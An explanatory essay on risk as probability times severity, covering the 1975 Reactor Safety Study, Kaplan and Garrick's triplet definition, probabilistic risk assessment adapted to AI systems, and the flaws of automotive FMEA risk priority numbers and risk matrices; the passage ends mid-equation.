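# Risk as probability times severity, from single failures to cascades and interacting agents

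## What probability times severity means

In engineering and regulation, risk is a measure of possible harm that combines its likelihood and severity. In its simplest form, it is the probability of a failure multiplied by the severity of its consequences. Engineers use this product to compare different dangers, such as a worn brake hose and a cracked steam pipe, and decide which to fix first. It works well for a machine whose faults don't spread, but is less reliable when one failure sets off others or when the parts of a system change their behaviour in response to each other, as traders in a market do.

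The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five technical uses of the word "risk", including an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its expectation value, which is its probability multiplied by its severity. Mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the 17th century, but calling them "risk" is much more recent. The Reactor Safety Study, a US study of nuclear accidents from 1975, introduced this use into risk analysis, and it is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. People hardly use it in ordinary speech. A newspaper reader who learns that a risk has fallen will probably assume that accidents have become less frequent, when the analyst may mean that they are just as frequent but less severe.

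### The terms

A system is an organised set of parts, or components, that performs a function in a stated environment. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) counts people, data and services as components along with hardware and software, so by its definition a control-room operator is part of the system, just like a valve.

A failure is an event in which a component or system does not do its job, so someone has to specify the job first. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires this for any claim about reliability, the probability that a system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Its definition of failure covers unacceptable means as well as wrong results, so a program that reaches the right answer through an unauthorised action has failed. Under this definition, a program succeeds if it recognises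 that its reasoning is unsupported and hands the case to a human. Two analysts with different definitions of failure can therefore calculate different failure rates from the same log.

Severity is the size of the harm if the failure happens, in a stated unit such as deaths or dollars. The Department of Defense sorts severity into four categories, from Negligible (a loss below $100,000, or an injury that causes no lost workday) to Catastrophic (a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more). The top category has no upper limit, so it includes both one death and a thousand deaths.

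Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts failures. Ten crashes are a good record over a billion miles but a terrible one over a thousand. For military equipment, the Department of Defense suggests measuring exposure in flight hours, miles, missile firings or years of service. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues add task-hours and tool calls (a program's requests to other software).

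Risk also differs from hazard, which is only a source of danger. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference with the ocean, which is the same hazard whether someone crosses it in a rowboat, at great risk, or in the liner Queen Elizabeth, at small risk.

### Probability and frequency

Kaplan and Garrick use separate words for two ideas that are both called "probability". A frequency is the measured result of repeated trials. If a company runs 2,000 pumps for a year and 20 of them seize, the frequency is 1 in 100 per pump per year. A probability, in their usage, is a person's degree of belief, given what they know, expressed as a number.

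They define such a number using a lottery basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence that a blindfolded person will draw a coupon numbered 632 or lower. The same figure can express confidence about a horse race, or about a reactor accident, where nobody can run the trial a thousand times. Two rational people with identical evidence should arrive at the same number. The belief can also be about a frequency. For example, an analyst might be 90 per cent confident that the pumps seize less often than 1 time in 50.

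The probability in the risk formula can be an observed frequency or an expert's belief, and the result looks the same either way. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts an early official estimate for a reactor accident that could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The US Atomic Energy Commission put the accident's probability in the range of one in a million per reactor per year. That figure came from a poll of experts, so it recorded their beliefs, and the commission conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an analyst can treat a failure frequency as known when it comes from long and well-documented use of a component, but an expert's estimate for a new type of component needs continual updating.

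### The formula and its units

With p for the probability of a failure over a stated exposure and S for its severity, the formula is

R = p × S

If a pump has a 1 in 100 chance of seizing each year and each seizure costs $10,000, R is $100 per year. "Per year" comes from the probability and "dollars" from the severity. A risk figure is meaningless without its unit, and changing the unit can change what is being compared. The reactor estimate is 0.0034 deaths per reactor per year if S is measured in deaths, and $7,000 per reactor per year if S is measured in property damage. To add those two results, someone must first decide how many dollars count as much as a life.

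Most things can go wrong in more than one way. A scenario is one particular way, from first fault to final harm, and the general formula adds up the products for all of them:

R = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + … + pₙSₙ

Suppose the pump can also leak (5 chances in 100 a year, $2,000) or burst its casing (1 in 1,000, $500,000). Multiplying each probability by its severity gives $100 a year for the leak, $100 for the seizure and $500 for the burst, or $700 in total. Kaplan and Garrick point out that the scenarios must not overlap, or the sum will count the same event twice.

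The total is an expected loss, meaning an average over many years or many pumps. A firm with 1,000 such pumps should expect 50 leaks, 10 seizures and one burst casing in an average year, at a total cost of $700,000, or $700 per pump. No single pump costs $700 in a year, and about 94 in every 100 cost nothing.

Pan and colleagues write the same quantity in a form that suits a record of incidents, as the probability of a violation times the average severity of the violations that occur:

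R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The letter E stands for the average, and the vertical bar means "given that". For the pump, the chance of some failure is 0.061 a year and the average failure costs about $11,475, so their product is again $700. An engineer who had seen only the first few dozen failures could easily estimate an average cost that is far too low, because of 61 failures, 50 cost $2,000 and one costs $500,000. A spread of outcomes has a heavy tail when rare, very large losses make up much of the total. Pan and colleagues regard heavy tails as common among AI agents, which are programs that take actions with tools as well as answering questions.

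### Two faults with one score

Probability times severity is $100 a year for both the seizing pump and an explosion that would cost $100 million and has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of happening each year.

| | Seized pump | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cost if it happens | $10,000 | $100 million |
| Expected loss | $100 a year | $100 a year |
| Chance of at least one in 30 years | 26% | 0.003% |
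| Standard deviation of the yearly loss | about $1,000 | about $100,000 |

The standard deviation, a measure of how far yearly losses typically scatter around their average, is a hundred times larger for the explosion. This hardly matters to an insurer covering a million identical plants, which would pay for one explosion in an average year and could fund it with $100 from each plant. The average is a poor guide for the owner of a single plant. With $1 million in reserve, the owner could pay for any likely number of seized pumps but not for one explosion. Kaplan and Garrick object to "probability times consequence" because it equates such cases, and prefer "probability and consequence".

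The two equal expected losses also rest on different amounts of evidence. A company with 1,000 plants sees about ten seized pumps a year, so it soon knows whether 1 in 100 is right. It would wait a thousand years, on average, for one explosion, so its figure of one in a million is a degree of belief. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a year, and the company won't be able to tell from its records.

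The product, expected loss, is still the right quantity to minimise for somebody who looks after many similar things and can absorb the worst loss among them. To them, a dollar saved on pumps is worth as much as a dollar saved on explosions. Expected loss becomes a problem when people use it for decisions in which those conditions do not hold.

### Official definitions

Regulators mostly define risk as a combination of probability and severity, without specifying that the two be multiplied. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Department of Defense's definition likewise combines how severe a mishap would be with how likely it is, where a mishap is an unintended event that causes injury or damage.

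*Framing Risk* (2023), part of an AI risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, describes risk as the "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which may be good or bad. For harmful events, it calls risk "a function of" the harm and its likelihood. A function is any rule that turns inputs into an output, such as multiplication or a lookup table. "Composite measure" suggests a single number, so NIST's wording comes closest of the three to implying a product, but NIST nowhere prescribes multiplication.

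The military standard combines severity and probability without multiplying them. An engineer picks one of the four severity categories and one of six probability levels, joins them into a code such as 1D, and reads the risk level from a table. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the new definitions, Rodriguez (2012) explains that this code replaced older terms, including a value from 1 to 20. The code keeps both the severity and probability ratings visible. The 2012 edition also defines severity and probability separately, unlike the previous edition. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended version of September 2023 as current.

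The table ranks the two faults differently even though their products are equal. With a year as the exposure and the standard's example values for the probability levels, the seized pump is Probable and Negligible, which ranks as Medium. The explosion is Remote and Catastrophic, which ranks as Serious, so here the table gives extra weight to catastrophe. But if the explosion's probability were even slightly below one in a million, it would be Improbable, and both faults would rank as Medium. The table also discards information about severity in the Improbable row, where a loss of $200,000 and an equally likely loss of $100 million receive the same level, although their products differ by a factor of 500.

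### Systems that adapt, and three assumptions

A complex adaptive system has many parts that change their behaviour in response to one another. A car engine has hundreds of parts but isn't a complex adaptive system, because a piston moves by the same laws whatever the fuel pump did earlier. In road traffic, drivers adapt to one another. If a city closes a bridge, some drivers choose other routes, others meet the new queues and leave home earlier, and a pattern forms that nobody planned. Drivers also adapt to safety measures. If engineers widen a road, people may drive faster on it, so the old accident rate may no longer apply.

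The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the climate, ecosystems and the world economy as examples of complex systems with so many possible interactions that important aspects of them are unpredictable, though it adds that reasonably reliable statements can be made about many other aspects. Calculating risk as the sum of probabilities times severities assumes that the analyst knows the scenarios, that severity is a property of the component that fails, and that probabilities are stable and independent. These assumptions may not all hold in complex systems.

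The sum includes only the listed scenarios. Since no term is negative, every omission makes the total too low. Kaplan and Garrick accept that any list is incomplete and propose adding an entry for "other" scenarios, with a probability that reflects how many years have passed without one. This is better than leaving them out, which treats their probability as zero. It works less well for a system that keeps changing, because years without an accident under the old arrangement are weak evidence about the new one.

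The formula also assigns one severity to each failure, as if the damage depended only on the part that failed. That is nearly true for a seized pump. But when a power line fails, the damage depends on how heavily loaded the other lines are at that moment. In the North American blackout of 2003, the result was a cascade, a chain in which one failure causes others or makes them more likely. Harm can even arise when no part has failed by itself. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, but a list of components and their severities has no obvious entry for it.

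A probability estimate also has to stay accurate long enough for someone to use it. NIST warns that some risks may be latent and grow as AI systems adapt and evolve, and Pan and colleagues want engineers to retest the affected parts whenever a model, prompt or tool changes. Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures also requires those failures to be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example of how this assumption can fail. A factory hall contains three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But a single fire, or the same maintenance mistake made on each valve, can disable all three. This is called a common-cause failure, because several components fail together from a shared cause. Suppose the chance of such a fire is 1 in 100,000. The chance of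 losing all three valves is then also about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the figure from multiplication, and making each valve ten times as reliable would leave it almost unchanged.

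## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

By 1975 the United States had about 50 commercial nuclear plants and about 200 reactor-years of experience with them (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). No core had melted in that time, so nobody could measure how often cores melt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called by its report number, WASH-1400, tried to calculate the rate from more common failures, such as those of pumps, valves and operators. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that spent three years and about $4 million on the study.

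The team borrowed methods that the Department of Defense and NASA had developed over the previous ten years. Engineers now call the approach probabilistic risk assessment. They list a system's accident scenarios and calculate the probability and consequence of each.

### From a broken pipe to a melted core

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of split uranium atoms keep decaying. The heat quickly falls to a few per cent of its operating level but then declines slowly, and without cooling it can still melt the fuel, which melts at about 5,000°F (2,760°C). Rasmussen's team considered two main routes to a melt. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or vessel breaks, the cooling water escapes, and the emergency cooling also fails. In a transient, an event such as a power cut forces the reactor to shut down, and then either the shutdown system or the systems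 that remove the leftover heat fail.

An event tree starts with one initiating fault and follows it forward in time, with a branch wherever a safety system may work or fail. Here is a small one with invented numbers. A cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency cooling should then flood the core, but it fails 1 time in 100. If the core melts, water sprays should wash radioactive material out of the air inside the containment building, and they fail 1 time in 10. The analyst multiplies along each branch:

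| Emergency cooling | Sprays | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | No melt | 990 in 1,000,000 |
| Fails | Work | Melt, small release | 9 in 1,000,000 |
| Fails | Fail | Melt, large release | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The chance of a melt from this fault is the sum of the last two rows, 1 in 100,000 per year. An analyst would repeat the exercise for every other initiating fault and add up the results.

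The 1 in 100 for emergency cooling has to come from somewhere, although the complete system may never have failed in service. A fault tree supplies it by working backwards from the failure to its possible causes. Suppose the system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both send water through a single valve. Each pump fails to start 1 time in 20. Both must fail to stop the water, so the analyst joins them with an "and" gate and multiplies, which gives 1 in 400, or 0.0025. The valve sticks shut 1 time in 200 (0.005), and 1 time in 400 (0.0025) a maintenance crew has left the water supply closed. Double pump failure, a stuck valve and a closed supply are each enough to stop the water, so they meet at an "or" gate, where the analyst adds:

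0.0025 + 0.005 + 0.0025 = 0.01

(Adding slightly overcounts the cases in which two causes occur together. The exact answer is 0.00997.)

An engineer can also use the tree to decide what to fix. Perfect pumps would prevent a quarter of the failures, and a perfect valve would prevent half. Engineers formalise this kind of comparison in importance measures.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if the 1 in 10 for the sprays is their chance of failing when emergency cooling has already failed. If both systems draw power from the same supply, that chance might be 1 in 2, and a large release would be five times as likely. Rasmussen's team built a separate model for such common-cause failures, and the model drew much criticism.

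### From scenarios to a curve

The number of people an accident kills depends on how much radioactivity escapes, which way the wind blows and how many people live downwind. The team used weather records from reactor sites and census population figures to calculate the probability and health effects of 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population.

In the small example, suppose that a small release kills one person. A large release kills 10 people if the wind blows towards farmland, which it does nine times in ten, and 1,000 if it blows towards a town. To draw a risk curve, the analyst sorts the scenarios by number of deaths and adds up their probabilities from the bottom row:

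| Scenario | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance per year of at least that many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small release | 9 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Large release, wind to farmland | 9 in 10,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Large release, wind to town | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The curve plots the last column against the number of deaths. Both quantities span several powers of ten, so Rasmussen's team used logarithmic scales.

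For real reactors, the team estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The most likely melt would kill nobody and cause less than $1 million of property damage outside the plant. The chance per reactor per year was 1 in 3 million for an accident with at least 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for at least 100, and 1 in 100 million for at least 1,000. By these estimates, about one melt in 150 would kill at least 10 people, and about one in 5,000 would kill at least 1,000.

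The curve includes only deaths within about a year of the accident, so it omits later cancers. For a one-in-a-million accident, the team estimated about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades, in a population that would normally have 17,000 a year. The extra cancers could total thousands.

The team compared its results with other disasters. With 100 reactors running, an accident that killed at least 1,000 people would happen about once in a million years, as often as a meteorite would kill that many in the United States. The comparison also shows why a curve is more informative than a ranking. Plane crashes that killed at least 100 people happened about once every 2 years, and explosions that deadly happened about once every 16. For at least 1,000 deaths, explosions were more frequent, at about once every 120 years compared with once every 2,000 for plane crashes.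 Deciding which is riskier therefore requires choosing a size of accident or a way to weigh large accidents against small ones.

### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick built a general definition of risk on this kind of analysis. In their view, a person who wants to know a risk is asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for one scenario form a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), in which s is the scenario, p its probability and x its consequence. The risk is the whole set:

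R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The first three columns of the table of deaths are a risk in this sense, and the curve plots it. The consequence can be more than one number. For a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, Kaplan and Garrick give a two-way table of the probability that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation.

Kaplan and Garrick give two reasons for calling "probability times consequence" misleading. It treats the explosion and the seized pump alike, and it reduces a whole curve to its mean. The mean in the example is 0.000118 deaths a year, and about 85 per cent of it comes from the accident that kills 1,000 people. A second reactor whose only possible accident kills one person, about once in 8,500 years, would have the same mean. It is about twelve times more likely than the first to kill somebody, but it cannot kill 1,000 people. The two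 curves cross, and Kaplan and Garrick deny that either risk is simply larger.

An analyst can still turn a curve into one number by weighting each level of damage, for example by counting a thousand deaths in one accident as worse than a thousand separate deaths. Kaplan and Garrick permit this but warn that it throws away a great deal of information. They would rather show a decision-maker the curves for two designs and ask whether the safer one is worth its extra cost. That is good advice for comparing two options, but when someone has to rank hundreds of possible repairs, a single weighted number is hard to avoid.

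A single curve also does not show how confident the analyst is. Kaplan and Garrick replace it with a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. An analyst might be 90 per cent confident that accidents with at least 100 deaths happen no more than once in a million years, but only 50 per cent confident that they happen no more than once in 10 million years. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, restated the definition as the "complete set" of triplets. He advised analysts to begin by describing the scenario in which everything goes as planned, since every accident is a departure from it.

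### Scenarios missing from the list

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study distrusted its results because no list of accidents is complete, and the worst danger may be one nobody thought of. Rasmussen's team accepted that it could not prove its list complete, but argued that a large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel, which narrows the search, and that a systematic search was unlikely to miss an accident big enough to change the total risk much.

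Kaplan and Garrick argue that an incomplete list of accidents is not by itself a reason for the country to stop building reactors, because the list for any alternative is incomplete too. To estimate the frequency for their extra "other" row, they apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief with new evidence, to the number of years without an unlisted accident.

A calculation shows how strong that evidence was in 1975. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that unlisted melts happen once in 100 reactor-years or once in 10,000. After 200 reactor-years without one, Bayes' theorem cuts the engineer's belief in the higher rate from 50 per cent to 12 per cent. If the choice is instead between once in 2,000 and once in 20,000, the same record cuts it only from 50 to 48 per cent. The record could therefore rule out frequent unlisted melts, but not unlisted accidents that would make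 melts several times as common as the study predicted. It also gave no information about severity, which is also needed for the "other" row.

Their argument about alternatives is also limited. People have probably seen more of the possible accident scenarios for a technology with a century of accidents than for one with 200 reactor-years of operation, so the gaps in the two lists may not be equally large.

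### The Lewis review and the regulator's response

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission called the study "soundly based and impressive" in a press release when it published it. Representative Morris Udall then wrote to the commission with misgivings, particularly about the Executive Summary. The commission appointed a group of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both critics and defenders of the study.

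Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but found serious faults in how Rasmussen's team had used it. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had understated its margins of error, which it had put at a factor of five in either direction for probabilities. The team had too little data, used some statistical methods wrongly and could not properly quantify common-cause failures. Its trees treated valves as either open or shut, although real valves also leak, and represented fires poorly, because fires vary in size and duration. The reviewers doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the total risk as the team had concluded.

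Other errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as staff had done in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It also often chose pessimistic values out of regulatory habit. Nobody could say which set of errors was larger.

Lewis and colleagues agreed with the critics that a complete list of accident scenarios is impossible in principle. They asked instead for reasonable assurance that the missing scenarios add little to the risk. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify high confidence in a melt probability far below the upper limit set by operating experience. The Bayesian calculation above supports him, at least for a technology as young as nuclear power was then.

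Lewis and colleagues trusted the study more as a guide to which accidents matter most. The study team had found that a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow only one way, contributed most to the chance of a melt in pressurised-water reactors. The problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors by the time of the review, and that was worth doing whether the true chance of a melt was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

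In January 1979 the commission's chairman sent Congress a policy statement that accepted these findings (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. Its staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision.

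This division was sensible because an error that halves every scenario's estimated probability leaves their order unchanged. However, an error that affects some scenarios more than others, such as a poor model of common-cause failures, can change the order as well.

Part of the industry defended the study's numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and, at worst, less than four times too low. But it also found that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

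Lewis and colleagues had also complained that the commission neglected transients, small leaks and human error, all of which Rasmussen's team had identified as important. Ten weeks after the policy statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and coolant escaped. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that probabilistic risk assessment now plays a major role in US reactor regulation.

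### Predicted and actual core melts

Commercial reactors have now run long enough to check the prediction of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) counted three core-melt accidents at commercial plants worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000, or ten times the prediction.

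The total has since grown to about 20,000 reactor-years, with no further core melts. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, listed 417 reactors in operation in July 2026, and running roughly that many for twelve years adds about 5,000 reactor-years.

The ratio also depends on what counts as one event. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once, but three reactors melted down there. The table compares the two ways of counting for several periods.

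| Period | Reactor-years | Accidents | Ratio to prediction | Melted reactors | Ratio to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Chernobyl | 4,000 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Start to 2014 | 15,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Start to July 2026 | 20,000 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| After Chernobyl to July 2026 | 16,000 | 1 | 1.3 | 3 | 3.8 |

The rate looks high if the period stops just after an accident and low if it starts just after one. The full record to 2026 is the fairest choice because nobody picked its end to include or exclude an accident. The study gave a rate per reactor, so someone estimating how many cores will melt should count reactors. Someone testing whether the prediction was wrong should count accidents, because the three meltdowns at Fukushima all resulted from one tsunami and are not independent evidence.

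By that test, the record suggests that the prediction was too low but does not prove it. If the true rate were one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing three or more by now would be about 8 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three accidents are compatible with any rate between about one in 32,000 and one in 2,300. The study's own uncertainty factor of five allowed for rates up to one in 4,000.

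The comparison also applies the prediction to a type of reactor the study did not cover. Rasmussen's team studied pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors in the United States, while Chernobyl had a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction. The team also warned against applying its rate to future plants, which it expected to be safer.

The causes of the accidents are more informative than the ratio. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known type of risk. They attribute the meltdown at Three Mile Island mainly to poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, which Rasmussen's team had left out when estimating how often emergency cooling water would fail to arrive. Chernobyl resulted from harmful actions by operators, which risk analyses at the time did not cover. Known risks had therefore caused one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the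 predicted rate.

This fits the critics' view that the main weakness was what the list left out. The evidence is thin, though, because one accident could match a prediction by chance, and because Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would class Fukushima as an underappreciated risk too. They found a similar gap between known and actual risk in the early years of the Space Shuttle.

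### Adapting the method to AI

Fault trees need failure rates for components, and none are available for AI systems. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails and combine the figures, but a neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Developers also keep changing AI systems through further training and new releases, so a rate measured last year may not apply to the current system. AI systems may also fail in ways their designers never considered. The paper compares assessing their risk to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running.

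Even if failure data for AI systems existed, it would miss some of the harm. Unlike a cooling pump, an AI system can do damage by working well, for instance by writing convincing fraudulent messages for a criminal. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore tell assessors to look for harm from both competence and incompetence.

To find scenarios, an assessor works through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, specialised knowledge and means of acting on the world, and the areas of society it could affect. The assessor takes one aspect at a time, such as knowledge of computer security, and imagines it at its highest plausible level with everything else unchanged. The assessor then traces how harm could spread from the system to people and institutions, much as an event tree traces the path from a broken pipe to a radioactive release.

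Assessors estimate the probabilities from test results, examinations of the model's internal workings and experience with comparable systems, which substitute for failure rates. They compare each scenario with reference scales that give concrete examples of different levels of likelihood and severity. They then choose a band, typically a power of ten wide, instead of a precise figure, and write down their evidence, assumptions and reasoning. The framework's workbook combines the estimates in a report card.

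The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but multiplying them increases the uncertainty. If the chance of a harm is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, and its cost is between $1 million and $10 million, the expected loss is between $1,000 and $100,000 a year. Ranking two harms is meaningless when most of their ranges overlap.

Adding the estimates is also a problem because Kaplan and Garrick require scenarios that don't overlap, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap so that assessors miss less. Overlap helps when drawing up the list, but an assessor who adds overlapping entries will count some harms twice.

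Written reasoning addresses one of the main complaints about the 1975 study, that reviewers couldn't follow its calculations, but it cannot make up for missing evidence. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a test can show that a system has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one does not show that the system lacks it. When an assessor puts a harm in a low band because tests found nothing, the figure is still mostly a degree of belief.

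## How carmakers rank possible failures

A fault tree starts from one accident and works back to its causes. Carmakers usually work in the opposite direction, using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They take each part of a car in turn, identify the ways it could fail, called failure modes, and trace the effects of each. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2019) calls FMEA the most commonly used risk analysis method in the car industry. Engineers can't remove every fault before production starts, so they also use the analysis to decide which faults to fix first.

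### Three scores and their product

VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a guide from the German car industry association, divides the analysis into seven steps. A team plans the project, breaks the product into parts, lists what each part must do and works out how each function could fail. The team then scores the failures, chooses improvements and writes up the results. The guide recommends involving customers and suppliers early, because a fault found after launch may lead to a recall.

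The team gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) rates the effect, occurrence (O) rates how often the cause will arise, and detection (D) rates how hard the fault is to catch in advance, with 10 for a fault that tests would almost certainly miss. Traditionally, the team then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

The number runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team starts with the highest. Here are two invented failures:

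| | Brake hose bursts | Dashboard trim rattles |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 10 | 4 |
| Occurrence | 2 | 5 |
| Detection | 5 | 5 |
| Risk priority number | 100 | 100 |

Replacing the scores with probabilities and dollar losses breaks the tie. Suppose an occurrence score of 2 means one car in a million and a score of 5 means one in 2,000. A burst hose costs $10 million in deaths and damage, and a rattle costs $100 to repair. The expected loss is then $10 per car for the hose and 5 cents for the rattle. The hose is 200 times worse, assuming tests are equally likely to miss either fault.

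The scores hide this because they are ranks. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, explains that ranks record only an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying by it has no meaning. If the industry had numbered its top severity level 20 instead of 10, the levels would be in the same order, but the hose would score 200 and the rattle would still score 100.

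Wheeler also found that the 1,000 combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs, with as many as 24 combinations sharing the same one. Although the scale goes up to 1,000, an RPN of 360 is higher than the RPN of 862 combinations. A hazardous failure that occurs without warning in about one car in three, with a moderately high chance of detection during design, has an RPN of 360. So does a fault in fit and finish that affects as many cars but escapes detection.

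*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) also notes that the risk priority number (RPN) is more sensitive to small changes in some cases than in others. If severity and occurrence are both 10, one extra point for detection adds 100 to the RPN. If they are both 2, it adds 4. The paper does not condemn scoring itself, but this arithmetic is awkward for any team whose members disagree by a point.

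Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that the severity scale combines four kinds of effect, from annoyance to loss of safety, into one ranking. He also asks why a hazard should count as less severe because someone can detect it. That objection is only partly right. Catching a fault in the factory doesn't make a crash less deadly, but it does make the crash less likely, so detection belongs in the calculation as a probability rather than as a rank from 1 to 10.

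### Action Priority

In 2019 AIAG and the German association merged their separate manuals into one handbook and dropped the risk priority number. In the presentation *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, Gray (2019), an AIAG director, says they dropped the number because it weights all three factors equally and gives many different combinations the same score, such as 80. Its replacement, Action Priority, is a lookup table that assigns each of the 1,000 combinations a High, Medium or Low priority. Severity has the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection. SAE International (2021), which publishes engineering standards, later included the method in its own FMEA standard.

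For a High priority, the team must find an improvement or document why the existing controls are adequate. The team should do the same for a Medium priority and may do so for a Low one. The table rates the burst hose Medium and the rattle Low, so they no longer tie. It also reverses some of the old rankings. A failure with scores of 9, 6 and 1 has an RPN of 54 but a High priority, while one with scores of 6, 7 and 10 has an RPN of 420 but a Medium priority.

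The table takes more than severity into account. A failure with scores of 6, 8 and 7 gets a High priority, above the burst hose, which is more severe but much rarer. Wheeler proposes a stricter method that ranks by severity first. He would score each factor from 1 to 5 and write the scores side by side as a three-digit code, so that 511 comes before 455. This avoids multiplication, but it puts a very severe failure that almost never happens, and that tests would catch, ahead of a slightly less severe one that happens constantly and escapes every test. Action Priority handles that case better because a failure with the lowest occurrence score is always Low.

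The change made less difference in practice than the arithmetic suggests. According to Quality Digest (2020), the previous approach already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. A team that followed this rule would not have ignored the brake hose. Action Priority makes more difference for failures of moderate severity, which the rule did not cover.

The ranking also depends on where a committee draws the lines between scores. Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020), a list of corrections to the handbook, changes one of these lines. The original text gave a severity of 10 to acute health risks for factory workers and 8 to chronic ones. The corrected text gives 10 to any health or safety risk for them. A chronic hazard with occurrence and detection scores of 5 therefore moves from Medium to High, although nothing in the factory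 has changed. The new severity scores may well reflect a better judgement about workers' health, but they are not measurements.

### When a risk matrix is worse than chance

A risk matrix, such as the US military's lookup table, is a grid with frequency on one axis, severity on the other, and a risk level or colour in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes fewer than 10 per cent. Very different risks often share a cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

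Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses an older edition of the military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably qualify for the top frequency category. The one-ounce spill has negligible severity and ranks as Medium, while the 10-pound spill ranks as High. But the first machine's 840 spills a week add up to 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much fuel as the second machine spills.

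Cox's most serious charge is that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe hazards tend to be the rarer ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his example. Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and every hazard satisfies

frequency = z − severity

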